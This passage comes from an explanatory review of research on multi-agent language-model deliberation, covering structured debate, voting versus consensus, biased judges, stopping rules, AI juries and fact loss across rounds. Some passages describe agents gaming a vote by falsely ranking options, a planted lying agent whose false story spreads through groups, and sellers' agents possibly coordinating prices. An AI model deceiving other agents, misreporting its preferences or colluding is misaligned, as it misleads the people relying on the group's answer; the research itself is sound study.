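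The single agent did better than DCI in six of the seven categories and by 0.60 points overall, using about 1/62 as many tokens. It also listed an average of 10.5 risks per task, compared with 4.3 for DCI, even though DCI has an agent dedicated to finding risks. On routine tasks, the DCI agents invented tensions and gave over-structured answers to simple questions.

DCI's best result was on hidden profiles, where it beat the single agent by 0.31 points. But this was probably a different kind of test from HiddenBench, where each agent holds private facts. DCI's published algorithm gives all four agents the same problem, and the single agent also saw the whole problem. Every system scored above 9, whereas groups on HiddenBench usually failed. The result suggests that DCI may be good at combining perspectives on a shared text, but it isn't evidence that DCI gets agents to reveal what only they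 know.

Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gave all these scores, and no people scored the answers. The model graded each answer for completeness, reasoning, risks, trade-offs and practical usefulness. It was not told which system had produced each answer, though a minority report is a strong clue. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 20 of the outputs. Both scored DCI higher than unstructured debate and lower than the single agent and the vote, but GPT-4o's scores for DCI and the debate differed by only 0.21 points.

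DCI produced a decision packet in every session and a minority report in 98% of them. The simpler systems never produced a minority report, but they had no stage that called for one. The high rate may even be a bad sign, because an agent that must fill in a section for dissent may invent some. At that rate, at least four of the five routine tasks, which had clear answers, must have ended with a minority report.

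Prakash removed parts of DCI one at a time to see how much each contributed. The average was 8.61 without the roles, 8.32 without the typed contributions and 8.33 without the algorithm for reaching a decision. All of these are higher than the full system's 8.24, though none of the differences is statistically significant. The comparison is also uneven, because the reduced versions ran on 25 tasks and the full version on 45. Leaving out the five routine tasks alone would raise the full version's average to 8.60. Prakash didn't complete the test that removed the workspace.

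The unstructured debate had none of these parts and no independent first answers, and it used about a twenty-fifth of the tokens that DCI used. Any of these differences, including the extra computation, could explain DCI's advantage.

### Lighter and stricter rules for messages

An operator can require structured messages without adopting the rest of DCI. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, tested a format with only three labelled fields on groups of three agents that answered medical questions. In the first round, an agent must support each claim with a "ground", meaning a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the second round, it must also say whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim by another agent, and give a ground for any disagreement. Agents may change their answer only if they see a more convincing ground or find a factual error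 in their own reasoning. The format makes answers about 9% longer and requires no extra rounds.

Wang and Yang designed their debate format for groups that agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In their example, three agents correctly recommend atropine for a patient with a slow heartbeat, but give three conflicting explanations of how the drug works. They measured how similar the reasoning was among agents that had chosen the same answer. On one set of 499 questions, similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.769 with ordinary debate and rose from 0.836 to 0.914 with the new format.

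This is a large effect, but agents can also score higher on similarity by repeating one another's wording, and the format makes them respond to one another's claims. Ratings by three human annotators correlated only weakly with the similarity score, at 0.31. Agents that reason similarly can also share a mistake. In the experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, the group with the most similar answers was the least accurate. The format's clearest benefit is that an auditor can check a named ground more easily than a vague paragraph.

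*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a stricter system, PERSUASIO, in which an agent's options depend on the move it is answering. An agent can respond to a claim by asking why, claiming the opposite, conceding it or questioning it. It can respond in much the same ways to any one of the reasons the other agent gives. The program keeps a list of the statements each agent is committed to, adding the claims it makes and removing those it retracts. The dialogue ends when an agent concedes its opponent's original claim or withdraws its own.

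Conceding therefore has a definite consequence here, unlike in DCI. But a language model has to classify the move each sentence makes, and if it misclassifies a polite acknowledgement as a concession, it could end a debate that the agent hadn't given up.

### Agents that propose and pass rules

In Nomic, a game that the philosopher Peter Suber published in 1982, players take turns proposing changes to the game's own rules. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) is a simpler version for ten open models. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes and justifies a law for a legal dilemma, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. Each agent then votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns 10 points, while a tie earns every agent 5. The laws apply to the dilemma, so passing one doesn't change the game's rules as it would in Nomic.

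In groups of ten different models, agents voted for their own proposals between 3% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. In groups of five copies of one model, the figure was 87% for Llama 2 and 74% for Qwen3. Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity discourages self-voting. It may, but the mixed groups were also twice as large, which alone can change the results. For example, the paper reports that votes connected agents more densely in same-model groups, with 0.25 of all possible links compared with 0.11 in mixed groups. Group size alone produces these figures, because each agent has one vote per round, which covers one of its four peers in a group of five and one of its nine in a group of ten.

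The points also reward deadlock. If five agents all vote for themselves, they earn 25 points between them, while a clear winner would earn only 10. A quarter of the rounds in mixed groups ended undecided. Hota and Jokinen did not assess the quality of the winning laws, and their procedure has no amendments or appeals.

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let agents write binding rules. In one game, six agents repeatedly decided how much money to put into a shared pool, which grew by half before the program divided it equally. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments to the group's rules, and a majority vote decided which passed. These groups scored higher than groups without rules on a scale combining productivity, survival and harm. But they scored lower, by 0.376 to 0.472, than groups with a fixed rulebook that a search program had developed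 in earlier runs.

The researchers then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter. The fixed rulebook kept its instruction to contribute everything and now scored 0.477, while groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.536. So a procedure for amending the rules can be useful when conditions change, even if the agents write worse rules at first. The test used only one model, and a human operator who noticed the change could also have updated the fixed rulebook.

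### Scoring how a debate went

The grades in Prakash's experiment were for the final answers. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, also scored the discussions themselves, using four measures:

- Engagement is the average amount by which agents change their positions, with more weight for changes that come with good reasons.
- Responsiveness measures how often agents move towards the rest of the group's previous position, again with more weight for good reasons.
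- Influence asymmetry is high when agents keep moving towards the same colleague.
- Balance is low when disagreement disappears all at once, or repeatedly shrinks and grows.

A language model rates the reasons, and a program calculates the rest. To measure influence asymmetry, the program counts how often other agents move towards each agent, then divides each count by the total to get that agent's share p. With A agents, the asymmetry is 1 + (Σ p log p) / log A. It is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it. If three agents have 80%, 10% and 10% of the influence, it is about 0.42.

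Human annotators compared pairs of debates about politics and city planning and chose the one with the better discussion. The average of the four measures matched their choice 70% to 75% of the time, while a language model judge matched it 56% to 63% of the time. Whether the debate had reached consensus predicted their choice barely better than chance. However, the annotators were asked to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which the measures also count.

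On 100 exam questions, debates with high engagement scores were more often right. When the majority was wrong at first, high-scoring debates reached the right answer in 74% of cases and low-scoring ones in 40%. This doesn't show that better discussion caused the recovery, because a wrong majority can recover only if agents change their answers, and changing answers also raises the score.

The measures can penalise good behaviour. Suppose one agent in the hiring example from the first section reveals a decisive fact and the others immediately change their minds. Balance falls to zero because the disagreement ended in one step, and influence asymmetry rises because everyone followed the same agent. Pitre and colleagues designed the measures for debates in which every participant should have an equal say. They found that accuracy levelled off or fell when some of the scores were very high. An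 operator can use a bad score as a reason to read the transcript, but shouldn't train agents to maximise the score.

### Robert's Rules of Order

Henry Martyn Robert, a US Army engineer, published his manual for meetings in 1876, and many clubs, councils and associations still use its successors. Two parts of the 1915 edition, *Rules of Order* and *Art. VII. Debate*, contain the rules most relevant to agents. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) places Robert's Rules in a tradition of procedures that settle who may speak on what, rather than who is right. Each of the five rules below has a rough equivalent in computing, which makes the rules easier to compare with DCI.

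| Rule for an assembly | Equivalent in computing | Nearest rule in DCI |
|---|---|---|
| Members may speak only after the chair recognises them | Admission control | The program calls on agents at each stage |
| The assembly considers one motion at a time | A stack of motions | None, since up to five options compete |
| Speakers keep to the question | A relevance test | Each message names what it responds to |
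| Members may speak twice a day on a question, for ten minutes each time | Rate limiting | Two rounds by default |
| Members may not attack one another's motives | A restriction on message types | 14 permitted types |

Nobody seems to have tested whether Robert's Rules improve the decisions of AI groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) compares rules of order to the algorithms that decide "who says what when" in online discussions, but this is an analogy. Syed and colleagues ran about 17,000 simulations, but these tested a rule for choosing which arguments voters see before a poll. *Point of Order* (2025) comes closest to a test, with simulated participants in civic meetings and labels for motions and points of order, but it doesn't compare meetings with and without the rules. The closest experimental evidence is therefore Prakash's experiment, in which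 removing the typed contributions did not measurably lower the scores.

Still, the rules suggest what a test should look for. Recognition by the chair prevents people from talking at once, and it also lets the two sides alternate. When both sides want the floor, the chair should choose someone who disagrees with the last speaker. If four agents favour an option and one opposes it, the opponent would speak right after the first supporter instead of possibly last. A program that collects all messages at once doesn't choose who speaks next, but it can alternate between the two sides when it pastes the messages into each prompt.

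Considering one motion at a time works well for editing a text, where the assembly settles each amendment before returning to the main motion. It works less well for choosing between competing options. In the hiring example, someone could move to hire B, and all three agents would vote in favour before anyone had proposed A. Most motions also need a second member's support, so that the assembly doesn't spend time on an idea that only one person favours, but in a hidden profile that idea may be the right one.

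A program enforcing the relevance rule would need a model to judge what is off topic. The model might reject a fact whose importance becomes clear only when another agent adds a second fact. Human assemblies can correct such mistakes by voting to let a member continue after a ruling against them. Agents would need some form of appeal too.

Limits on repeated speech address a weakness of language models. Hu and Qu found that simply repeating a wrong answer could make models adopt it. Robert's Rules also prevent members from speaking a second time while someone who hasn't spoken wants the floor. But a limit for each agent doesn't help if five copies of a model each make the same point once. The program would also have to merge duplicates, as DCI does in its second stage.

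The ban on attacking motives allows a member to condemn a proposal in strong terms but not to question why a colleague supports it. Members should also avoid names and say, for example, "the member who spoke last". This is weaker than response anonymization, because everyone still knows who that is. Banning questions about motives would do little harm among copies of one model that work for the same owner. It would be harmful in a market, because a seller's agent profits from a high price, which is a good reason to doubt its claims about quality.

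Robert's Rules also protect minorities when a discussion ends. Closing debate while some members still want to speak takes a two-thirds vote. The chair must ask for votes against a motion even when everyone seems to be in favour, a practice that dates from 1604. An operator can easily copy this by asking every agent for objections before accepting a unanimous answer, although DCI's minority reports on routine tasks suggest that some agents will invent objections.

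## Reaching a decision: votes, consensus and judges

If agents still disagree at the end of a discussion, the same positions can produce different winners under different decision rules.

### Five agents, two winners

Suppose five agents must choose between plans A, B and C for repairing a website. Three of them like A best, B almost as much, and C least. The other two like B best, then C, and consider A dangerous. The table shows how this example turns out under the rules that Kaesberg and colleagues tested, and when a judge decides instead.

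| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | Each agent names one option | A wins by 3 to 2 |
| Ranked vote | Each agent ranks the options, and the lowest total wins | B wins with 8, ahead of A with 9 and C with 13 |
| Approval vote | Each agent names every option it accepts, here its top two | B wins with 5, ahead of A with 3 and C with 2 |
| Cumulative vote | Each agent divides 25 points between the options | B wins by 86 to 39 if A's supporters split their points 13 to 12 and the others give B everything |
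| Majority consensus | The agents talk until more than half agree | A wins at once |
| Supermajority or unanimity | The agents talk until more than 66%, or all, agree | No decision yet |
| Judge | Another agent reads the answers and gives the final one | Depends on the judge |

Neither A nor B is the true winner, because a simple vote leaves out the warning that A is dangerous and a ranked vote overrides an outright majority. If all five agents work for one owner, the warning is useful evidence and B is probably the safer choice. If they have different owners, A's supporters could manipulate the ranked vote by falsely ranking B last. The totals would then be 9 for A, 10 for C and 11 for B, and A would win with the lowest total.

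### How much of debate's gain comes from voting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues tested whether discussion adds anything to a vote on independent answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, ranging from arithmetic to common sense. The copies also debated under three patterns of who communicates with whom, each run for two, three or five rounds, and every debate ended with a majority vote.

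| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of the nine debates | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Voting alone produced the whole gain over a single agent, and adding discussion made the result worse. For Qwen, voting's lead over debate depends on the arithmetic test, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate setup with the best overall score was right 76% of the time. On the other six tests, the two were practically equal, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the debate. With Llama, the vote stayed about two points ahead even without arithmetic.

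The researchers also tried an impractical version in which software froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. With five rounds of debate, Qwen's accuracy rose to 82.9%, so agents in ordinary debates seem to abandon many right answers. A usable version, in which agents kept answers that matched the previous round's majority, reached 76.3% after two rounds, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than the plain vote.

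Discussion may help more in groups of different, stronger models. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B and found that voting was more accurate after debate than without it.

### Votes compared with consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues tried to vary only the decision rule in debates between three copies of a Llama 3 model. Kaesberg's thesis covers the same experiments and adds a judge and a mathematics test, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. The table gives average scores in percent and omits approval voting. The small model has 8 billion parameters and the large one has 70 billion.

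| Test | Small, votes | Small, consensus | Large, votes | Large, consensus | Large, judge | Large, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| Harder knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Graduate science | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 42.9 | 45.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| Multi-step questions | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 82.9 | 78.2 |
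| Murder mysteries | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Hard mathematics | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 26.7 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. With the small model, consensus was 2.8 points better on the three knowledge tests, and voting was 13.2 points better on reading comprehension, multi-step questions and murder mysteries. But two-thirds of voting's advantage comes from the murder mysteries, where the small model had trouble following the instructions in the consensus version. With the large model, consensus did slightly better than voting on the mysteries and almost twice as well on mathematics.

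Voting kept a large lead only on reading comprehension. On that task, the small model did better with voting when the text contained the answer, and better with consensus when the agents had to say that the answer was missing. Requiring agreement may therefore protect a group from inventing answers.

A single large-model agent reasoning step by step beat both voting and consensus on five of the seven tests. In the small-model runs, voting and judging took about 15 times as long as this kind of single agent, and consensus about five times as long, although these times include waiting in a queue. Voting needed 3.38 rounds on average and consensus 1.42, mainly because agents had to talk for three rounds before they could vote. This also makes voting and consensus harder to compare, since longer discussions lowered accuracy in the same experiments.

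Under approval voting, agents approved of so many answers that 59% of discussions on the general knowledge test had no winner by the fifth round. Showing voters who had proposed each answer, or how confident the proposer was, made no clear difference to results under the other voting rules.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, compared consensus with ranked voting on 264 questions about whether Japanese statutes support a legal claim.

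| Model | Ranked vote | Consensus | Best method without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5% | 64.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4% | 87.2% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.8% | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.2% | 88.6% | 90.0% |

They conclude that consensus suits larger models, which can correct one another, and that voting suits smaller ones, which agree too easily. All four models fit this pattern, but results under the two rules differ by only about six to eleven questions. For Qwen3-32B, the best method was a plain vote on three independent answers.

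### Letting a judge choose

A judge can choose the right answer even if only one agent gave it. If the judge can also write its own answer, it can be right when every agent is wrong, which is impossible with a vote. But the result then depends heavily on one model.

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) tested whether elaborate procedures beat a judge that picks the best draft. Five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions, and four procedures selected a winner from the drafts. GPT-4o then graded the selected answers.

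| Procedure | Model that selects | Wins | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best draft | GPT-4o | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| Debate between agents defending each draft | GPT-4o | 13.8% | 15,884 |
| Rank the drafts without names | GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Score the drafts on several criteria | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6% | 8,346 |

The test favours the winner, so the result may exaggerate how badly discussion lost. GPT-4o both picked the best draft and graded the results, so its grades may partly reflect agreement with its own choice. Ranking and scoring involve no discussion, only a weaker model choosing from the same drafts. The paper describes one-to-one comparisons with the simple pick, yet the four win rates add up to about 100%, as they would in a single four-way contest. In such a contest, a procedure could win rarely even if its answers were almost as good as the winner's.

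Claude 3.5 Haiku regraded the answers and agreed with GPT-4o in 68.4% of cases. The benchmark includes reference answers, so the share of correct answers would have been a more convincing measure. The debate is the fairest comparison because GPT-4o also selected its winner. The debate used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the simple pick.

A strong judge can also make a debate look more useful than it is. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, had GPT-5-mini score the arguments of smaller models on eight criteria, such as evidence and logic. With this judge, three Phi-4-mini agents answered 67.2% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 60.4% under majority rule. On questions about contracts, three Llama agents with the judge reached 69.8%, the best result for that group. But GPT-5-mini alone scored 83.4% on the contract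 questions, so an operator would have done better to ask it directly.

### Biased judges

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, measured how easily irrelevant changes sway a judge. A model compared two answers to the same question, and the researchers then changed something about the prompt and asked again. In the debate version, a second model criticised the judge's verdict before the judge decided. These are the results for a 32-billion-parameter judge with DeepSeek-V3 as its critic, on 480 pairs of answers:

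| Change to the prompt | Same verdict, judge alone | Same verdict, after one round with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 77.2% | 59.4% |
| Make one answer longer | 73.6% | 64.0% |
| Add that most people prefer one answer | 72.8% | 64.2% |
| Ask the judge to solve the problem first | 79.5% | 64.4% |

Further rounds recovered little of the lost consistency. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure counts every changed verdict, including those that changed at random. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could make verdicts less stable without pushing them in any one direction.

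Judges that worked separately did better. Another model that read several independent judgments and picked one was about as biased as a single judge, but it was less biased when it wrote its own verdict. An operator can also run each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and accept the verdict only if it stays the same. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, since Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

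### When to stop

Many systems stop as soon as all agents agree. Wang and colleagues tested how safe this is on 4,158 questions from eight subjects, with three agents and four rounds of answers. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Including questions on which all three were wrong from the start, about one in seven unanimous final answers was wrong.

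Their alternative lets the system act only when a single answer remains plausible:

1. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the program averages them.
2. Using questions with known answers, the program sets a cutoff that about 95% of the right answers clear.
3. For a new question, the program keeps every option that clears the cutoff. If exactly one remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

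For example, the agents might give option A an average probability of 92% and option B 8%. In mathematics, where the final-round cutoff was 26%, only A remains and the system acts. In engineering, where right answers sometimes received very low probabilities, the cutoff was 0.5%, so both options remain and a person decides.

In the last round, the method found more than one plausible answer in 81.9% of the cases where the unanimous answer was wrong and 31.9% of those where it was right. A person checking these cases would have to review about 1,095 right answers to catch 480 wrong ones. In law, the method flagged almost everything, including 95.9% of the right answers. In mathematics, it caught only 11.4% of the wrong ones.

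A much simpler rule, under which the system acts only if the top answer has an average probability of at least 95%, caught 79.4% of the wrong answers and flagged 26.8% of the right ones. The more complex method does guarantee that the right answer is among the remaining options about 95% of the time on average, but only if new questions resemble the old ones and the operator fixes the number of rounds in advance.

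Bilgin and colleagues stop a debate when the agents' answers are concentrated enough, even if they aren't unanimous. They measure concentration with entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents that chose each answer. H is zero if all agents agree and rises as their answers spread out. The debate ends when H falls below H_max(1 − e^(−0.14n)), where n is the number of agents and H_max is the entropy if every option were equally popular.

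With seven agents and four options, the threshold is about 1.25. A 4–3 split, with an entropy of 0.99, ends the debate, but a 4–2–1 split, with an entropy of 1.38, doesn't, even though the leader has four votes in both. With ten options, the threshold rises to about 2.08, so even a 3–2–2 split ends the debate. This helps explain why the rule uses so many fewer tokens. On a ten-option test with seven Phi-4-mini agents, it reached 45.0% accuracy with 3,150 tokens per question, compared with 43.2% and 4,801 tokens for stopping at a majority.

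Deciding when to stop a debate and choosing the answer are separate skills. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to do both for groups of small Llama agents. On a general knowledge test, the full system scored 67.2%, compared with 63.6% when it only chose the answer and 62.4% when it only decided when to stop and left the answer to a majority vote. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) presents a stopping rule based on a judge's score for agreement after each round, intended only to save computation. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) compares the current debate with similar earlier ones and stops only when a cautious estimate of the chance of being right is high enough.

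### What voting theorists mean by distortion

Voting theorists represent voters and options as points in a space, where a greater distance between a voter and the winning option means a worse result for that voter. A rule that uses only rankings ignores these distances. Its "distortion" is the highest possible ratio of the voters' total distance from the option it picks to their total distance from the best option.

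Suppose two options sit on a line at 0 and 1, and each voter prefers the closer one. Of 100 voters, 51 stand just left of 0.5 and 49 stand at 1, so a majority barely prefers option 0. The voters' total distance from option 0 is about 51 × 0.5 + 49 × 1 = 74.5, while their total distance from option 1 is about 51 × 0.5 = 25.5. The majority's choice therefore has about 2.9 times the total distance of the best option, because a vote counts weak and strong preferences equally.

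As the majority shrinks towards half, the ratio approaches 3. No rule that uses only rankings, without randomness, can guarantee a ratio below 3. If the vote is evenly split, half the voters may be near the middle and half at 1, or half at 0 and half near the middle. The rankings are the same in both cases, so whichever option the rule picks, the voters' total distance from it could be three times their total distance from the other. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that the best such rule achieves 3 for any number of options. Simple and ranked votes can do much worse. Their distortion can reach 2m − 1 for m options, or 19 for ten.

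Discussion can help by revealing how strongly voters care. If one voter from the middle and one from the right talk honestly and choose the option with the lower total cost for the two of them, they choose option 1. If all possible pairs of the 100 voters do this, 74% of pairs choose option 1. But *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) cites an example showing that even if every possible group of a fixed size reports the best option for its members, no method of combining these reports gets the worst case below 3.

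This distortion matters most when agents represent people with different interests. Cumulative voting lets these agents express strong preferences, but an agent can exaggerate by giving all 25 points to its favourite. For a factual question, whether an answer is right matters more than how many agents barely prefer it.

### Unanimous juries

Since 2020, the US Constitution has required unanimous verdicts for serious crimes in state as well as federal courts. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed 69 mock juries a filmed murder trial and required all twelve jurors, ten or eight to agree. Unanimous juries deliberated longer and discussed the evidence more thoroughly. Juries that needed fewer votes tended to stop soon after reaching the required number, and jurors in small minorities spoke less.

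Juries hang, or fail to reach a verdict, more often when they must be unanimous. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported in *The American Jury* (1966) that 5.6% of juries hung where the law required unanimity and 3.1% where it allowed majority verdicts.

AI juries can hang far more often. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Twelve copies of GPT-4o or Llama-4-Scout played the jurors, and 17 of 18 juries hung. GPT-4o juries changed about one vote per run, even when told to keep an open mind. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which simulates jurors in controversial criminal cases, also reports that early impressions are hard to change.

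Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavy alignment training, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish this. The prompts also gave each juror a fixed personality, biases, arguments to make and, in 12 of the runs, a starting vote, so an agent that never changes its mind may just be following its prompt. The film is also a poor standard for human behaviour, since in Kalven and Zeisel's research the majority on the first ballot prevailed in about nine out of ten cases.

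Ersoz did not test a majority rule, but those 12 runs all began with eleven votes for guilty and one against. A jury that needed only ten votes would therefore have convicted at the first ballot.

Agents without such fixed roles have the opposite problem and agree too quickly. In Kaesberg's experiments on the general knowledge test, 59.5% of the discussions that required unanimity ended in the first round, and fewer than 3% lasted until the fifth. When only a majority was required, 80% ended in the first round. Unanimity therefore lengthens discussions among agents, as it does among jurors, but longer discussions don't necessarily help. In Bilgin and colleagues' test with seven Phi-4-mini agents and ten options, unanimity used 40% more tokens than majority rule and was no more accurate.

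None of these experiments measured whether unanimity makes agents examine the evidence more thoroughly. A hidden-profile task would be a good test, because a researcher could run the same agents under both rules and count how many private facts they mention before deciding.

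## What is recorded, and who can read it

A researcher who wants to count the facts that a group mentions needs a record of what its members knew and what they said. Transparency can mean keeping this record, letting agents read one another's messages, or letting human overseers read them. These choices have different effects. A complete log doesn't help agents that can't consult it, and a public price list may help sellers keep prices high.

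### How many facts survive three rounds

The first section mentioned that discussion can erase up to 72% of the important facts. This figure comes from DelibTrace, a method that Wan and colleagues published in June 2026. It works in six steps:

1. GPT-5 splits a background text into short statements that each make one checkable claim. It then merges duplicates and removes unimportant details.
2. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change someone's answer to a yes-or-no question about the case.
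3. It deals the facts out into four incomplete, partly overlapping sets. An average news case has 15.8 facts, and an average set contains 5.1 of them.
4. Each agent receives one set and an assigned answer, and writes a post that mentions all its facts.
5. In each of three rounds, every agent reads its own previous post and those of the agents it can hear, then writes a new paragraph.
6. After each round, GPT-5 checks which of the original facts each paragraph still contains.

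If K is the set of facts that the agents held at the start and S is the set of facts in their latest paragraphs, then

retention = |K ∩ S| / |K ∪ S|.

The numerator is the number of facts in both sets, and the denominator is the number in either. For the group as a whole, K contains every fact, so retention is the share of facts that at least one agent still mentions. In the hiring example, the three agents hold seven facts between them. If their last paragraphs mention only four, retention is 4/7, or 57%.

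The DelibTrace experiments used 710 ethical dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. Each group of agents consisted of copies of one model. The ranges below cover three topologies: all agents hearing all others, a chain, and a branching tree.

| Model | Critical facts kept, ethics, three rounds | Critical facts kept, news, one round | Critical facts kept, news, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
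| GPT-4.1 | 35.3–46.5% | 65.9–69.5% | 27.3–32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7–77.5% | 84.9–88.2% | 61.9–64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 77.2–78.3% | 92.4–93.1% | 70.2–71.5% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the topology. GPT-4.1 kept the most facts when every agent received messages from every other agent, but the other two models did about equally well under all three topologies.

Wan and colleagues also apply the formula to each agent separately, comparing its latest paragraph with its own initial facts. The scores for critical facts in news stories are then only 12% to 35%, but they are hard to interpret because an agent's score falls when it includes facts it learned from other agents. An agent in the hiring example starts with five facts. If it learns the other two and mentions all seven, it scores 5/7, or 71%. If it repeats only its own five, it scores 100%. The group score is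 therefore the better one to use.

### Lost from the discussion or from the record?

A fact that nobody repeats may still be available. People in a meeting don't restate everything they have agreed on, and an agent may stop mentioning a fact because the group has already taken it into account. DelibTrace checks only the latest paragraphs, so it can't tell such a fact from one the group overlooked. The program's log still contains the earlier posts, so the operator could recover nearly every fact from them.

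The agents themselves could not look up a fact once it had dropped out of every paragraph, because their prompts for later rounds contained the previous paragraphs but not the original list of facts. A system that keeps the whole discussion in each prompt might lose far fewer facts.

The format also encouraged agents to leave things out. The prompt told them to keep their facts and details as far as possible, but also to take account of everyone else's views and write just one paragraph. This may have been especially hard for GPT-4.1, which tends to be brief. When the researchers asked each model to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

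Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents revise their posts three times without hearing from anyone, to separate the effect of discussion from that of repeated rewriting. On news stories, these agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in a full discussion, so rewriting alone explains less than a third of the loss.

Conformity may not explain much of the rest. Agents told to be stubborn disagreed for longer but kept hardly any more facts. The more likely cause is that agents use their limited space to respond to one another's opinions and leave out the evidence.

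Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts in news stories, while groups of three different GPT models kept 35.7%. Most of this difference may come from Gemini and Qwen keeping more facts anyway, rather than from mixing models. When all agents heard one another, groups made up of only GPT-4.1, only Gemini or only Qwen kept an average of 56%.

How much harm these losses do is less clear. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the facts that at least one agent still mentioned would seriously mislead a reader about the case. For news stories, the share of sets of remaining facts judged misleading rose from 33.9% after one round to 58.4% after three. They also tested groups of agents on dilemmas that people had judged almost unanimously and that a single model with the full text had judged correctly. The groups got 19.2% of these wrong. Wan and colleagues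 attribute the errors to the lost facts, but DelibTrace also assigns agents their initial answers, and agents defending a wrong assigned answer could cause the same errors.

The label "critical" is also uncertain. Human annotators asked to pick the critical fact from a pair agreed with GPT-5 76.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Fact ledgers and checkpoints

Wan and colleagues suggest several remedies for future work, including a shared ledger of evidence, explicit tracking of caveats and a check before the group settles on an answer. They have not tested any of them.

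In the hiring example, a ledger could be a numbered list that the program keeps separate from the agents' messages. Before any discussion, each agent would enter its five facts and say where it got them. The program would merge the duplicates, leaving seven entries, and paste the list into every later prompt. Agents could dispute an entry or add a caveat to it, but they couldn't delete it. Before the vote, each agent would have to say which candidate each entry supports. The count would be four to three for candidate A, even if no agent had mentioned A's reference since the first round.

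Indirect evidence suggests that having agents enter their facts in a ledger could work. In Li and colleagues' experiments, groups solved far more hidden profiles when every agent had to disclose all its information in the first round, which amounts to the same thing. The nearest existing design is the shared workspace in Prakash's DCI system, but Prakash didn't complete the test that would have shown whether the workspace helps.

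A ledger might also help agents catch a liar. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false story based on a news article, while the others held true facts from the article. GPT-4.1 recognised every false story when it had the whole article and the researchers asked whether the story was misinformation. In discussion, however, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the false story. Of the groups that picked it up early, only 12.6% had dropped it by the end. (The honest agents also kept just 19.3% of the critical facts. The paper compares this with 46.5% in groups without a liar, but that matches its figure for ethical dilemmas. For news stories, the figure was 32.2%.)

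The comparison exaggerates what a ledger could do, because the agents in the discussion were not told to look for misinformation. A ledger could also make a lie more persuasive. Hu and Qu found that models readily accept a wrong claim that looks like a retrieved reference, and they may also accept a false entry in an official list. Each entry therefore needs a source that another agent or a program can check.

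A basic ledger would be easy to test by repeating DelibTrace with the original facts in every prompt. The test should measure whether groups reach better answers, because the ledger would contain every fact whether or not the agents used them.

### Private channels and public prices

A shared ledger suits agents that work for the same owner, but it is less suitable for competing sellers, because customers benefit when sellers don't coordinate. Anthropic studied competing sellers in the pricing game from the first section, where all the sellers paid the same wholesale price.

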